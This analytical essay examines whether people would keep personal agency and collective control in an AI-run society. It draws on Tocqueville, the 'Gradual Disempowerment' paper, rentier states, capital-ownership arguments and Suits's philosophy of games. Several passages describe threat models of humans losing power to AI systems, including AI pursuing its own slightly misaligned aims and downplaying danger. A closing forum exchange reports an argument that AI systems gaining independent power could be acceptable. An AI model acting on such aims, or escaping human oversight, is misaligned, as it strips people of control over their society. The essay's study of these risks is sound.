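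His account also counts against relying on an energetic minority, because the guardian covers society with a network of small, complicated rules that even the most original minds cannot get through.

Tocqueville called a state with an elected head and an all-controlling administration a "short-lived monster", because bad rulers and an incapable people would soon ruin it. The people would then either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. A competent AI administration could prevent that collapse, since nothing would go wrong badly enough to force a change.

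*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar decline inside institutions. Sahoo argues that governments come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they bypass it, and officials lose the ability to contest the AI's decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, this becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These timelines follow from equations Sahoo chose and are not forecasts.

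Tocqueville thought people could resist. He recommended local bodies of ordinary citizens, strong private associations, a free press, and courts that have to hear the humblest complaint. Most of these protect people and also give them practice in running things. Governments today do far more for their citizens than any did in 1840, and people in rich democracies still sue them, march against them and vote them out. That suggests people can depend on a capable administration for a long time and still keep their political habits, at least where these remedies exist.

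### Whether serious interests have to start early

*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the optimistic reply that the engineer will find something else to do. On this view, which the essay calls "the balance answer", once machines run the reservoir, different people will take up painting, nursing, philosophy or local politics, according to taste.

The essayist accepts that a good society without work might look like this from the outside, but denies that it would come about by itself. Serious engagement with art, craft, care or civic life needs what the essayist calls formation, meaning practice from an early age in a community that has real standards. This has to happen in childhood and adolescence. With more free time, people who already read will read more and dabblers will dabble more, but people who don't read won't start.

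If this is right, the argument from diverse interests is incomplete. Rawls's Aristotelian Principle is about abilities people have already developed, so it barely applies to someone who never developed any. How varied people's lives were in an AI-run society would then depend on what adults had done with them as children, decades earlier. The essayist adds that governments can't solve this by naming art or care as everyone's new purpose, because people would start to do the official activity for show.

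The claim about the window is weaker than the claim about formation. If keen young readers become keen old readers, the cause may be early reading or a lasting temperament. The essay itself describes artistic motivation as a stable drive that some people have and others lack, and that free time cannot create. A drive that stable should survive automation. The two ideas are compatible if early training only brings out a drive that some children already have, but then better schools would help only those children.

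One commenter on the essay asked what happens to people who don't want to be excellent and find meaning in the mundane. That is a fair question about what makes a life good, but such people wouldn't keep difficult skills alive. The essayist concedes that nobody knows where to find enough mentors for billions of displaced workers, which is a more practical problem. Automation might help, since it would free many skilled adults to teach, provided they started before losing their own skills.

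### Nine successors for every ten practitioners

Some arithmetic shows how little separates the two sides. Suppose a million people play the cello well, and each of them trains an average of *r* others to the same standard. After *n* generations the number of good cellists is

*N* = 1,000,000 × *r*ⁿ.

If *r* is 0.9, about 35% of the original number, or 350,000 people, remain after ten generations. If *r* is 1.02, the number grows to about 1.22 million. The decline at 0.9 would be easy to overlook, because ten generations take at least 250 years and each would have only a tenth fewer cellists than the one before.

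Suppose a typical player teaches thirty pupils over a lifetime. If 3% of them become good players who teach in turn, *r* is 0.9 and the skill slowly dies out. If 3.4% do, which is four more pupils in every thousand, *r* is 1.02 and the skill slowly spreads.

While a society needs a skill, shortages tend to correct themselves. If the town runs short of engineers, their pay rises and more students train as engineers. Once the skill is no longer needed, this correction stops, and only enjoyment, status and tradition keep the ratio up. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether the ratio then stays below one. It will differ between skills, so some could vanish while others flourish. Personal agency may not depend much on which skills survive, as long as many do, but collective control requires particular ones, such as the ability to check what an AI system is doing.

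The ratio can also change as numbers fall. A rare skill impresses people more, which might attract pupils and stop the decline. But a lone cellist has no quartet to join and may have no teacher within reach, which would speed up the decline. Variety worsens the shortage of partners and teachers by dividing people among more pursuits. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* presents a model in which splitting skills among specialist groups makes a culture more likely to lose them. Its example is Norse Greenland, which had several thousand people at most and may have been too small to sustain its specialists once it lost contact with other Norse settlements. A world of eight billion people can sustain many more specialties, though a skill with only a few hundred masters might still be at risk.

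Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, thinks the collapse model is wrong because it treats everyone as identical. Real societies contain older experts, the "grandmothers" of the title, who pass on knowledge to help their dependents and apprentices. Even a small group of them would stop the stock of knowledge from falling to zero. In the cello example, if *r* is 0.9 but another 10,000 people in each generation learn the cello whatever anyone else does, the number of players settles at 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100,000, a tenth of the original number. But these experts gained their judgement over decades of practice, and a society three generations into automation would have very few of them unless somebody had kept training people.

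### Tutors, archives and Plato on writing

The most hopeful reply is that better teaching will raise the ratio. Karpathy's ideal tutor would have to keep only those four extra pupils in a thousand. Some economic research supports this. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn skills by working beside experts. Automating junior work raises output at once, but it can push novices towards weaker mentors and slow the spread of the best methods, even if just as many novices have jobs. But if automation also lets the best experts run more projects, each of them can train more novices, and good methods spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better. The second case also requires experts to have work for novices to do, and in an AI-run society they would have very little.

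AI tutors and good records might also preserve a skill when no living person has it. The usual objection is that manuals leave out too much. Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "An art which cannot be specified in detail cannot be transmitted by prescription". Polanyi says such an art passes from master to apprentice by example. Ide also cites a study of a large company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. But Polanyi's objection applies more to books than to machines that can perform the skill. A robot that plays the cello can demonstrate a bow stroke repeatedly and correct the pupil's wrist. If that works, an AI tutor could reteach a lost skill to a future generation, as the Baffin Islanders did for the Inughuit.

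AI could teach people the skills they have lost, which is a serious answer to the claim that those skills are gone for good. But being able to relearn a skill doesn't make anybody want to, and the answer works better for music than for politics. People who learned to check an AI system only from that system would have no independent way of knowing whether the lessons left something out.

Kallel and El Louadi object more generally that people have long raised alarms like this about new technologies. The most famous example is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that it would make people forgetful, because they would rely on written marks instead of their own memory, and that they would seem wise without being so. He was partly right, since hardly anyone now can recite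 an epic poem from memory. But writing also let people build on the work of strangers and compare arguments too long to remember.

Socrates also complains that a written text can't answer questions and only repeats itself. An AI tutor can answer them, which makes it better than a book in this respect but also makes the comparison with writing less reassuring. Readers still have to follow a book's argument themselves, and literate societies needed people who could. Someone who asks an AI system for a decision can skip the argument altogether, and in an AI-run society nobody else needs them to follow it.

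## The case that people lose control however active they are

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave the problem its name, argues that people could read the planning system's reasons, find a mistake and take it to the council, yet still fail to get it corrected. This doesn't require any AI system to seize power or anyone to become lazy.

People influence institutions on purpose, by voting, shopping, complaining and suing, but also just by being needed. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its citizens has nobody to tax. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". He said "life can only get so bad when you're needed",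 and he expects AI to end that need.

### Economies, cultures and states that can do without people

In the economy, people would lose their wages. Developed countries have historically paid 20 to 40% of their income to the owners of capital, such as buildings and machines, and most of the rest to workers. Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why the owners never ended up with nearly all of it. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less and workers earn more. Once robots can replace the workers, adding capital no longer raises wages, and the owners' share rises towards 100%. Workers would also lose the power to stop production by striking.

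People would still be customers, at least while they had money, so firms would have some reason to please them. But customers only choose among the things on sale, and don't decide how much of a country's land and electricity goes to data centres.

The need to make a living has limited culture, because ways of life that left their followers unable to work tended to die out. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an AI Alignment Forum essay that rejects much of the paper, accepts that this limit would disappear once AI did the work. A movement could then teach that people should never decide anything, and its members would still eat as well as everyone else. AI systems would also produce most of the songs, news and arguments people came across.

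As for the state, Duvenaud thinks democracy spread because it paid. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies. AI could supply the soldiers and the officials, and most of the tax revenue as well. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing work:

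(1 − *k*) / (1 + *η*(1 − *k*)).

Here *k* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *η* measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. If *η* is 0.5, an illustrative figure, the government can raise at most 46% of national income when *k* is 40%, 9.5% when *k* is 90%, and 1% when *k* is 99%. By then the government depends on AI companies for revenue and has to worry about keeping them happy.

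Governments have also shared power because they feared their people. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism survives its crises, cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was high. In Germany, Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s to draw workers away from the socialist party, which he had banned. AI-run police and surveillance could give governments much less reason to fear a revolt, so people might lose this influence at about the same time as their jobs.

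The three losses make each other worse. Suppose one AI company pays most of a city's taxes. It asks for quicker permits for its data centres, and the council lets an AI system grant them. Some residents object, but AI systems also write most of what they read on the subject, including accurate accounts of how much the delays cost. If the council refused, the company would move to the next city, and the money for the new clinic would go with it. After a few requests like this, the company is richer, the council decides less, and residents have come to see human approval as a waste of time.

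Duvenaud expects much the same in national politics. Candidates will promise to protect jobs or keep humans in the loop, and voters will elect them, but competition will keep them from following through once they are in office. He points out that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

Feedback can also work in people's favour, because voters who still have power can use it to tax the company, pay for independent news and make it harder for councils to give their powers away. So the argument has to explain why people would start losing power in the first place. The proposed explanation is competition: if AI does almost everything better or more cheaply, anyone who keeps people involved falls behind those who don't.

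### A city of athletes and scholars

Suppose the city is full of people like Marta, the cellist who lost her rehearsal hall. They all practise something difficult, half of them run marathons, and many read constitutional law in their spare time. None of them is passive like the humans in WALL-E. When the planning system closes another hall, two thousand of them march on the council with a strong legal argument.

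The council can ignore the marchers. Two hundred bus drivers can halt a city by striking because it depends on their work, which isn't true of two hundred cellists. The marchers don't pay for the city, staff it or defend it, so they can withhold only their votes, and the councillors they elect face the same company and the same threat to leave. Enfeeblement would make their position worse, but curing it wouldn't make the council depend on them again. So even if the argument from diverse interests is entirely right about personal agency, it doesn't rebut the case for gradual disempowerment.

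Being active may even add to the problem. Optimists count on people having more free time, but Duvenaud thinks free time is dangerous. Governments can tolerate protesters blocking roads when most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40% of the population could block roads all day, he argues, the state would either collapse or crack down. Wiblin pointed out that people would be losing their political power just when they had more ability than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud agreed, and said this ability would provoke the crackdown. Governments would also have less reason to let people move about freely, because nobody would have to get to work.

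Diverse interests create conflict if everyone lives on a fixed public income. A new wall for climbers leaves less money for cellists, so each group has a reason to argue that the other's way of life deserves less. Duvenaud compares these people to "a bunch of baby birds cheeping" for the same food. He admits that the comparison fails if they can together win a larger payment for everybody.

Character still matters somewhat, though. The people in this city would have been very useful thirty years earlier, when the council still needed them and could still refuse the company. People who read constitutional law for fun are more likely to notice what they are about to give away. But the argument does establish that people have to turn their activity into political power while they still have some, and that pursuits like playing the cello won't restore that power once it is lost.

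### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend very little on what their citizens produce. Political scientists call these rentier states, because they live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Irwin and colleagues mention Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and argue that such governments lose their incentive to look after their people. A government that lived on taxes from AI would lose that incentive in the same way.

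The richer Gulf monarchies are closer to the WALL-E scenario than Venezuela is, because their governments do provide for their citizens. Saudi Arabia is a fair example of comfort without collective control. It charges its citizens no income tax on their wages and gives them free health care, but it has no elected national parliament.

Whether oil *causes* this is less clear. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he controlled for income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing resource income didn't generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen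 Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that had gone to foreign companies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the money. A government that owned the AI companies outright might threaten collective control more than one that had to bargain with many of them for taxes.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It adopted universal suffrage in 1913, long before drillers struck oil in the North Sea in 1969. It later put much of the oil revenue into a public fund, and it is still among the most democratic countries in the world. Most rich countries would also already have elections, courts and a free press when they entered an AI-run society, so optimists can fairly cite Norway as evidence.

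But Norwegians still go to work. They pay income tax, staff the hospitals and serve in the army, and they could bring the country to a standstill by refusing to work. It is encouraging that Norway's democracy has coped with a great deal of unearned money, but it has done so while the country still depended on its citizens' work.

### Landowners who missed the factories

Duvenaud's favourite comparison is with the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. They could see what was happening, but they still mostly missed out on the huge new source of wealth that emerged around them.

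Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, tries to explain how this happened and why it might happen to human owners in an AI economy. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and they earned far more than land. Landowners couldn't buy a share of every business because most of the growth came from new firms, just as nobody today can invest in every startup. Landowners also knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus in rent. They didn't know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner kept whatever it earned above the rent.

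After that, arithmetic does the rest. If a fraction *l* of the economy's value leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is

(1 − *l*)ⁿ.

If owners fail to keep only 1% of the new value in each round, their share falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners have probably kept less than half of the new value. If they kept exactly half, they would own under 1% of the economy after seven rounds. They could be far richer than before and still own almost none of the economy, and faster growth would shrink their share sooner.

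Millidge offers the aristocracy as an intuition pump and gives no historical data. The comparison is also flawed, because England's aristocracy lost power to other people, first to mill owners and later to the descendants of workers, who got the vote. This moved power from a few people to many more, which is closer to a gain in collective control than a loss. For *everyone* to lose power in the same way, it would have to go to AI systems, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sees no reason why competition should cause that. An owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds.

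Millidge's last point is that people could lose control of the economy even if AI systems owned none of it. Shareholders already have little control over their companies' managers, who know and care more about what goes on inside. If the managers were AI systems, faster and cleverer than any shareholder, people could own the whole economy and have almost no say in it.

The British monarchy, which Duvenaud also mentions, shows where a loss of control can end. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what it collects or where the money goes. The monarchy is a poor example of how the loss happens, though, because England's kings didn't drift into being figureheads. Parliament's side fought Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, James II fled the country in 1688, and later monarchs had good reason to accommodate Parliament.

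### Whether owning the machines keeps people in charge

The main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people will stop earning wages, but some of them will own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and AI advisers can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can always run more copies, which pushes those wages down to the cost of running them, so the systems can't save much. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

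Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a related argument, in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and so earns the same return. Everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate, so today's shares of it never change. Millidge expects human owners' shares to be diluted away, which contradicts this forecast. Which forecast is closer depends on whether people can invest in the fastest-growing firms.

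Trammell's figures suggest that most of them can't. Much of the new AI wealth is in private companies that only large investors can buy into. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no stocks. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and a modest house in Kansas City doesn't help produce AI.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. American income before redistribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell thinks the coefficient could settle at something like 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich saved more and earned higher returns, as they do now, it would keep rising.

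*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this. Its author expects economic power to become highly concentrated and denies only that every human will lose it. The author guesses that a future in which AI systems do what people want but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This may be right as a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but it concedes nearly everything that a defence of collective control needs to show. If a few dozen owners and officials steer the world and eight billion people don't, humanity has kept control as a species, but people have lost it collectively, and it makes no difference to Marta whether a machine or a shareholder closes her hall.

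A small amount of generosity from the rich could end poverty without giving the recipients any say in whether it continued. *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their fortunes would have to double sixteen times before the gift was enough to provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. Sixteen doublings wouldn't take long in an economy that doubled every few months.

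Governments could make it a right instead, by taxing AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI use, collected in the country where people use it, so that countries without their own AI companies would get revenue too. They want it passed soon, while governments still have a reason to care. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a levy on AI and assumes that a government can collect it, but names politics as the real obstacle, because the AI's owner lobbies and threatens to leave, and the owner's home government retaliates.

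One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* commented that he has little idea what the companies he owns shares in are doing, and that many chief executives don't know much either, yet companies don't stray far from their shareholders' interests. He therefore expects AI-run companies to return most of the surplus to their owners. That is a good reason to expect shareholders to be comfortable, but it doesn't show that they will have control, since the passengers on the Axiom also lived comfortably under a system they didn't understand.

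### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that writers on gradual disempowerment describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that holds it back. Their scenarios show people standing by, although real people have tended to organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

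Jedlička expects people who lose out from automation to form movements against AI, and people who make their living from AI to form a bloc to defend it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of labour protection, might cope with the disruption better than the United States, and China's government can control deployment more tightly than either. The global and permanent decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen despite all of these differences.

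This criticism is fair, since a scenario without any politics is hard to believe. But Jedlička's examples are less helpful than they look. The Luddites and the Swing rioters lost, and he says that their direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, his more recent example, did win limits on the use of AI, but it worked because the studios still needed writers, and gradual disempowerment is about what happens when they no longer do.

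Jedlička notes that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did, so resistance has its best chance early on. He is also right that Kulveit and colleagues largely assume that AI-equipped security forces could suppress a revolution, though that assumption may well be correct.

People would also still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, replies to worries about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Crisis without Collapse* suggests why this might matter more than it seems to. The threat of revolt passes quickly, so nobody should trust a promise that a ruler makes under it. Giving people the vote is meant to make the promise last after the threat has passed. The paper adds that such concessions hold only while people keep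 up the political work. An active population would therefore matter a good deal, provided it was active in politics.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people would have time to respond. An AI takeover might not give them that chance, but they could see a gradual loss of control as it happened and use AI to help them deal with it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, their leaders would have truthful advisers, and none of them wants to lose power. Since they would deal with each other repeatedly, they should be able to agree on limits.

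*The Many Paths to Permanent Disempowerment* answers critics of this kind by describing eight ways people could permanently lose control. These could happen even if AI advisers don't scheme and people know how to build systems that they can switch off. In some of them, the people in charge cause the loss themselves.

To present the opposing view fairly, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes its own scenario in which people lose control. In it, around twenty leading AI companies compete, as do several blocs of countries. People who hand more over to slightly misaligned AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that excuse doing so. They also prefer AI systems that play down the danger. More careful people use AI less and start fewer companies, so they own a slightly smaller share of the world each year. The essay's author found this argument more convincing than expected.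 It depends on AI systems pursuing some worthless aims of their own, so it is weaker for a society where they reliably do what people ask.

### What nobody has shown

People often lose influence and get it back, so a loss of control should count as disempowerment only if it is hard to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Dependence alone isn't enough, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. The comparisons with oil states and landowners make a loss of influence fairly believable, but they give little reason to think it would be permanent, because even oil monarchies have fallen to revolutions.

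Duvenaud also concedes that humans might keep a small share of the machine economy's income forever, and says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they wouldn't. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%, but that estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. In the future he considers most likely, people gradually lose some of their power and then lose control to misaligned AI.

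The largest gap in the argument is the link between being needed for work or war and having political influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and aren't expected to fight, yet politicians court them because they vote, which counts against the argument. But pensioners live among workers who are related to them and expect to retire one day, so the example may not carry over to a society in which nobody works, which no country has yet tried.

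Kulveit and colleagues also start from the claim that today's institutions serve people reasonably well. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002, and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Other researchers dispute how much this proves. But if it is even roughly right, Americans in those decades had less control than the argument supposes, even though they were needed as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. They would then have less control to lose when AI replaced them, but also less power to prevent that replacement.

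## The case that chosen challenges are agency enough

Suppose people lose control of their society and can't regain it by voting or protesting. Marta can still play her cello. Some writers think challenges like this could give people enough agency, because a good life needs difficulty and people can set themselves difficulties when the world no longer supplies any. On this view, a woman who climbs a mountain when she could take a cable car exercises as much personal agency as one who has to cross it to reach a market.

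### The Grasshopper's utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave this view its classic statement in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue that takes the side of the idle insect in Aesop's fable. His short definition is that "playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Kontos (1981), in *Homo Ludens*, a review of the book, also sets out the full definition, which has four parts. In golf they look like this:

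- **A goal** that makes sense without the game: the ball ends up in the hole.
- **Permitted means**: the player hits the ball with a club.
- **Rules** that forbid easier means: the player may not carry the ball to the hole.
- **An attitude**: the player accepts these rules just because they make the game possible.

Someone who walks five miles to work during a bus strike also uses an inefficient method, but she isn't playing a game, because she would take the bus if she could. On Everest, Edmund Hillary used the best equipment he had, but Suits thought he would have refused a lift to the summit, because he wanted to climb the mountain, not just stand on top of it.

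Suits's Grasshopper also argues that the goal of work is to make work unnecessary. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the "Lusory Attitude"* (2026) quotes the passage. He says prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only to get something better, such as survival, and make as few of these sacrifices as they can. If they succeeded completely, they would have no reason to work, so whatever they did next must be what the work was for.

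The Grasshopper then imagines a utopia where machines do all the work. His disciple Skepticus complains that people there could not labour, govern, make art or do science, and the Grasshopper answers that they could still play games. Skepticus replies that scientists value the search as well as the answer. He mentions Alexander the Great, who despaired when he had no more worlds to conquer.

So the Grasshopper lets the old activities return as games. A bored man who likes carpentry builds houses nobody needs. A scientist works on a problem without looking up the answer already in the computers, just as people do today's crossword although the solution will appear tomorrow. Alexander could have given back everything he conquered and started again, so the Grasshopper concludes that he must have cared about having conquered it and not much about the conquering itself.

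The book ends less cheerfully than its reputation suggests. Skepticus says that not everyone likes games, and the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians decide that a life of only playing games is hardly worth living. He concludes that most people need to believe they are doing something useful. The fable offers no evidence for this prediction, but its author had the most reason to predict the opposite.

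The philosopher Christopher Yorke doubts that anyone can say what the utopians would play. Suits wanted games that would absorb as much energy as work does now, and Yorke rules out most of the candidates. Boxing injures people, the board game Diplomacy requires lying, Snakes and Ladders is pure chance, and people with endless time would exhaust chess. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the legal scholar John Danaher replies that better medicine could heal the boxers and that people could move on when they tired of a game. He also thinks that deceiving an opponent in Diplomacy isn't lying, because deception is part of the game and players aren't ordinarily required to tell the truth. He adds that most activities in such a world, including carpentry and scientific research, would be "games by default", so utopians would hardly need to invent any.

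### What survives when effort is redundant

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes two degrees of possible redundancy. In *shallow* redundancy, nobody needs to work for a living, but people still have reasons to do other things. A retired teacher might grow her own tomatoes because she wants good tomatoes. In *deep* redundancy, that reason disappears too, because a machine grows better ones. If a medicine kept people fit, they would not need to exercise, and if robots were better at bringing up children, even parents might question their purpose. Bostrom considers the loss of work a fairly superficial problem compared with deep redundancy.

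In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he compares the need to do things to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He asks whether people who didn't have to do anything would become "contented pleasure blobs". The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence" against futility. In the interview he builds up a good life in a similar way, starting with pleasure and then adding rich experiences such as the appreciation of beauty. Both could be valuable, but the passengers in *WALL-E* could have them without leaving their hoverchairs.

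People can exercise agency through what Bostrom calls artificial purpose. They can set themselves an arbitrary goal and make the method part of it, so that asking an AI system to do the job would not count as success.

Bostrom thinks some purposes that people hadn't simply made up would also survive. Suppose Ana cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to write him a song herself. No machine can satisfy that wish, however good its songs, because Ben cares partly about who writes the song. Bostrom's interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, adds that even a very good wedding speech might disappoint the couple if an AI system wrote it. Some traditions work the same way, since a robot that performed a family's rituals would not be keeping up the tradition. Bostrom suspects there are many "quiet values" of this kind, which people overlook while they have urgent problems.

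People can have these purposes without being better than machines at anything, but only as long as they want things from each other. Bostrom himself expects AI companions to become very good company. Marta has a purpose as long as her neighbours want to play with *her*. If they came to prefer a robot cellist that never missed a rehearsal, she would lose that purpose even if she played as well as ever.

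### Why Danaher prefers games to implants

Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) treats *WALL-E* as a future to avoid. In an interview on the podcast Mindscape (2020), he describes two ways to avoid it. People could try to keep up with machines by merging with them, through brain implants or closer dependence on outside devices. Or they could leave the necessary work to machines and take up activities whose rules they choose.

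He sees some merit in merging, which he calls the cyborg option, but he thinks it would preserve the worst features of working life. People who now compete for qualifications would compete for implants, and the rich might buy better ones. They would also escape the limits of biology but depend on whoever controlled the hardware. The Dublin Review of Books likewise attributes his verdict to the dependence on technology and the persistence of work.

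Danaher prefers the "virtual utopia", a slightly misleading name, since it doesn't require a headset. He counts any structured activity with a goal and chosen rules as a game, so baseball qualifies, and arguably knitting does too. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of the book, he expects this future to secure human agency and leave room for many alternative utopias, which makes it closely resemble Nozick's framework.

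Danaher tests the idea against four things that people get from work besides money: mastery of a skill, community, a way to contribute to society, and recognition. Games clearly provide mastery, community and recognition. His argument that they also let people contribute to society is weaker. He says that players add pleasure and meaning to each other's lives, which is true, but this is probably not the same kind of contribution that a nurse makes. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a paper on what employment research implies for a future with AI, names volunteering as an activity known to reproduce the benefits of paid work. This finding is encouraging for people without jobs, but volunteers usually help someone who needs it, so it is better evidence for useful unpaid activity than for games.

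Danaher's choice also means giving up some collective control. People who had enhanced their own minds might be able to check what AI systems were doing, at least for a while. Danaher describes the alternative to enhancement as ceding that territory to the machines.

### Whether the result has to matter

A woman could spend a night searching a forest for a lost child without knowing that a drone had found him at dusk and taken him home. She would plan her route, keep going in the rain and use everything she knew about the place. She would feel as though a life depended on her, and she would be wrong. Critics of the life of games suspect that it would always be like this. People would feel that they had agency without really having it, because nothing would depend on what they did.

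Robert Nozick's experience machine, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is the best-known argument that the feeling of doing something isn't enough. The machine stimulates a person's brain to give them any experiences they like, and they can't tell that these aren't real. Nozick thought people would have good reasons not to plug in. They want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, they want to be a certain sort of person, and they don't want to be limited to a reality that people have made. Someone who used the machine to experience climbing Everest would feel the cold and the fear without having climbed it.

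Nozick didn't test whether people would refuse for these reasons. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave. Only 13% did when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and about half did when he said they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared most about contact with reality, far more of them should have wanted to leave. De Brigard thinks that people mainly prefer whatever life they are used to, which would also explain why so many refuse to plug in.

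The groups were small, and about half the students in two of them would still have given up the only life they knew for a real one. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found that 29% of people would use the classic experience machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities. So familiarity explains part of the reluctance to use the machine, but people also seem to care about being able to do things.

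Nozick's first two reasons count strongly against a hoverchair with excellent films, but they barely apply to golf. A golfer really sinks the putt, and she may really be patient or brave. His third reason is a bigger problem for games, because people make up the rules, although a climber still deals with real rock. De Brigard's result also makes it harder to trust anybody's judgement about a life of games. People who find the idea empty today are used to a life of work, and people born into a life of games might like it only because they had known nothing else.

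The best reply to the critics is that sport and amateur music already matter to people without being needed. The woman in the forest wants the child to be safe, so she would stop searching if she knew the truth. Marta already knows that a machine could make a better recording, but she practises anyway because she wants to play, so her agency doesn't depend on a mistaken belief. People also still play chess although machines beat them. Danaher's interviewer, Sean Carroll, made a similar point about football, which people care about passionately even though everybody knows that people invented the rules. Danaher agreed that a society can come to treat a plainly arbitrary activity as the most important thing in it.

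That reply works for people who care about the activity itself, but not for people like Alexander, who care about the outcome. A doctor who went into medicine to cure people won't get much comfort from diagnosing patients whom a machine has already cured. Most amateur footballers and cellists today also have jobs to do or families who need them, so their enthusiasm shows that unnecessary challenges can make a good life better, but not that they can make up almost the whole of one.

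### Losing power peacefully

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful decline in human power could be a good thing. Like David Duvenaud, he used the example of the English aristocracy, but he drew the opposite conclusion. The aristocrats lost influence to industry, but they didn't necessarily become worse off as individuals, because the economy was growing. Most other people gained. If AI systems become powerful and pursue their own goals, people could still trade with them and prosper. The AI systems might also have interests that count morally, and Barnett compared letting them grow independent to letting children grow up.

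Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to sell once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on these as retired people do. Turner also doubted that the law would do much to protect people once they had lost their power over the courts and the use of force. Barnett replied that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, but most people don't live in fear of it, because the law protects them. Turner was not persuaded, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

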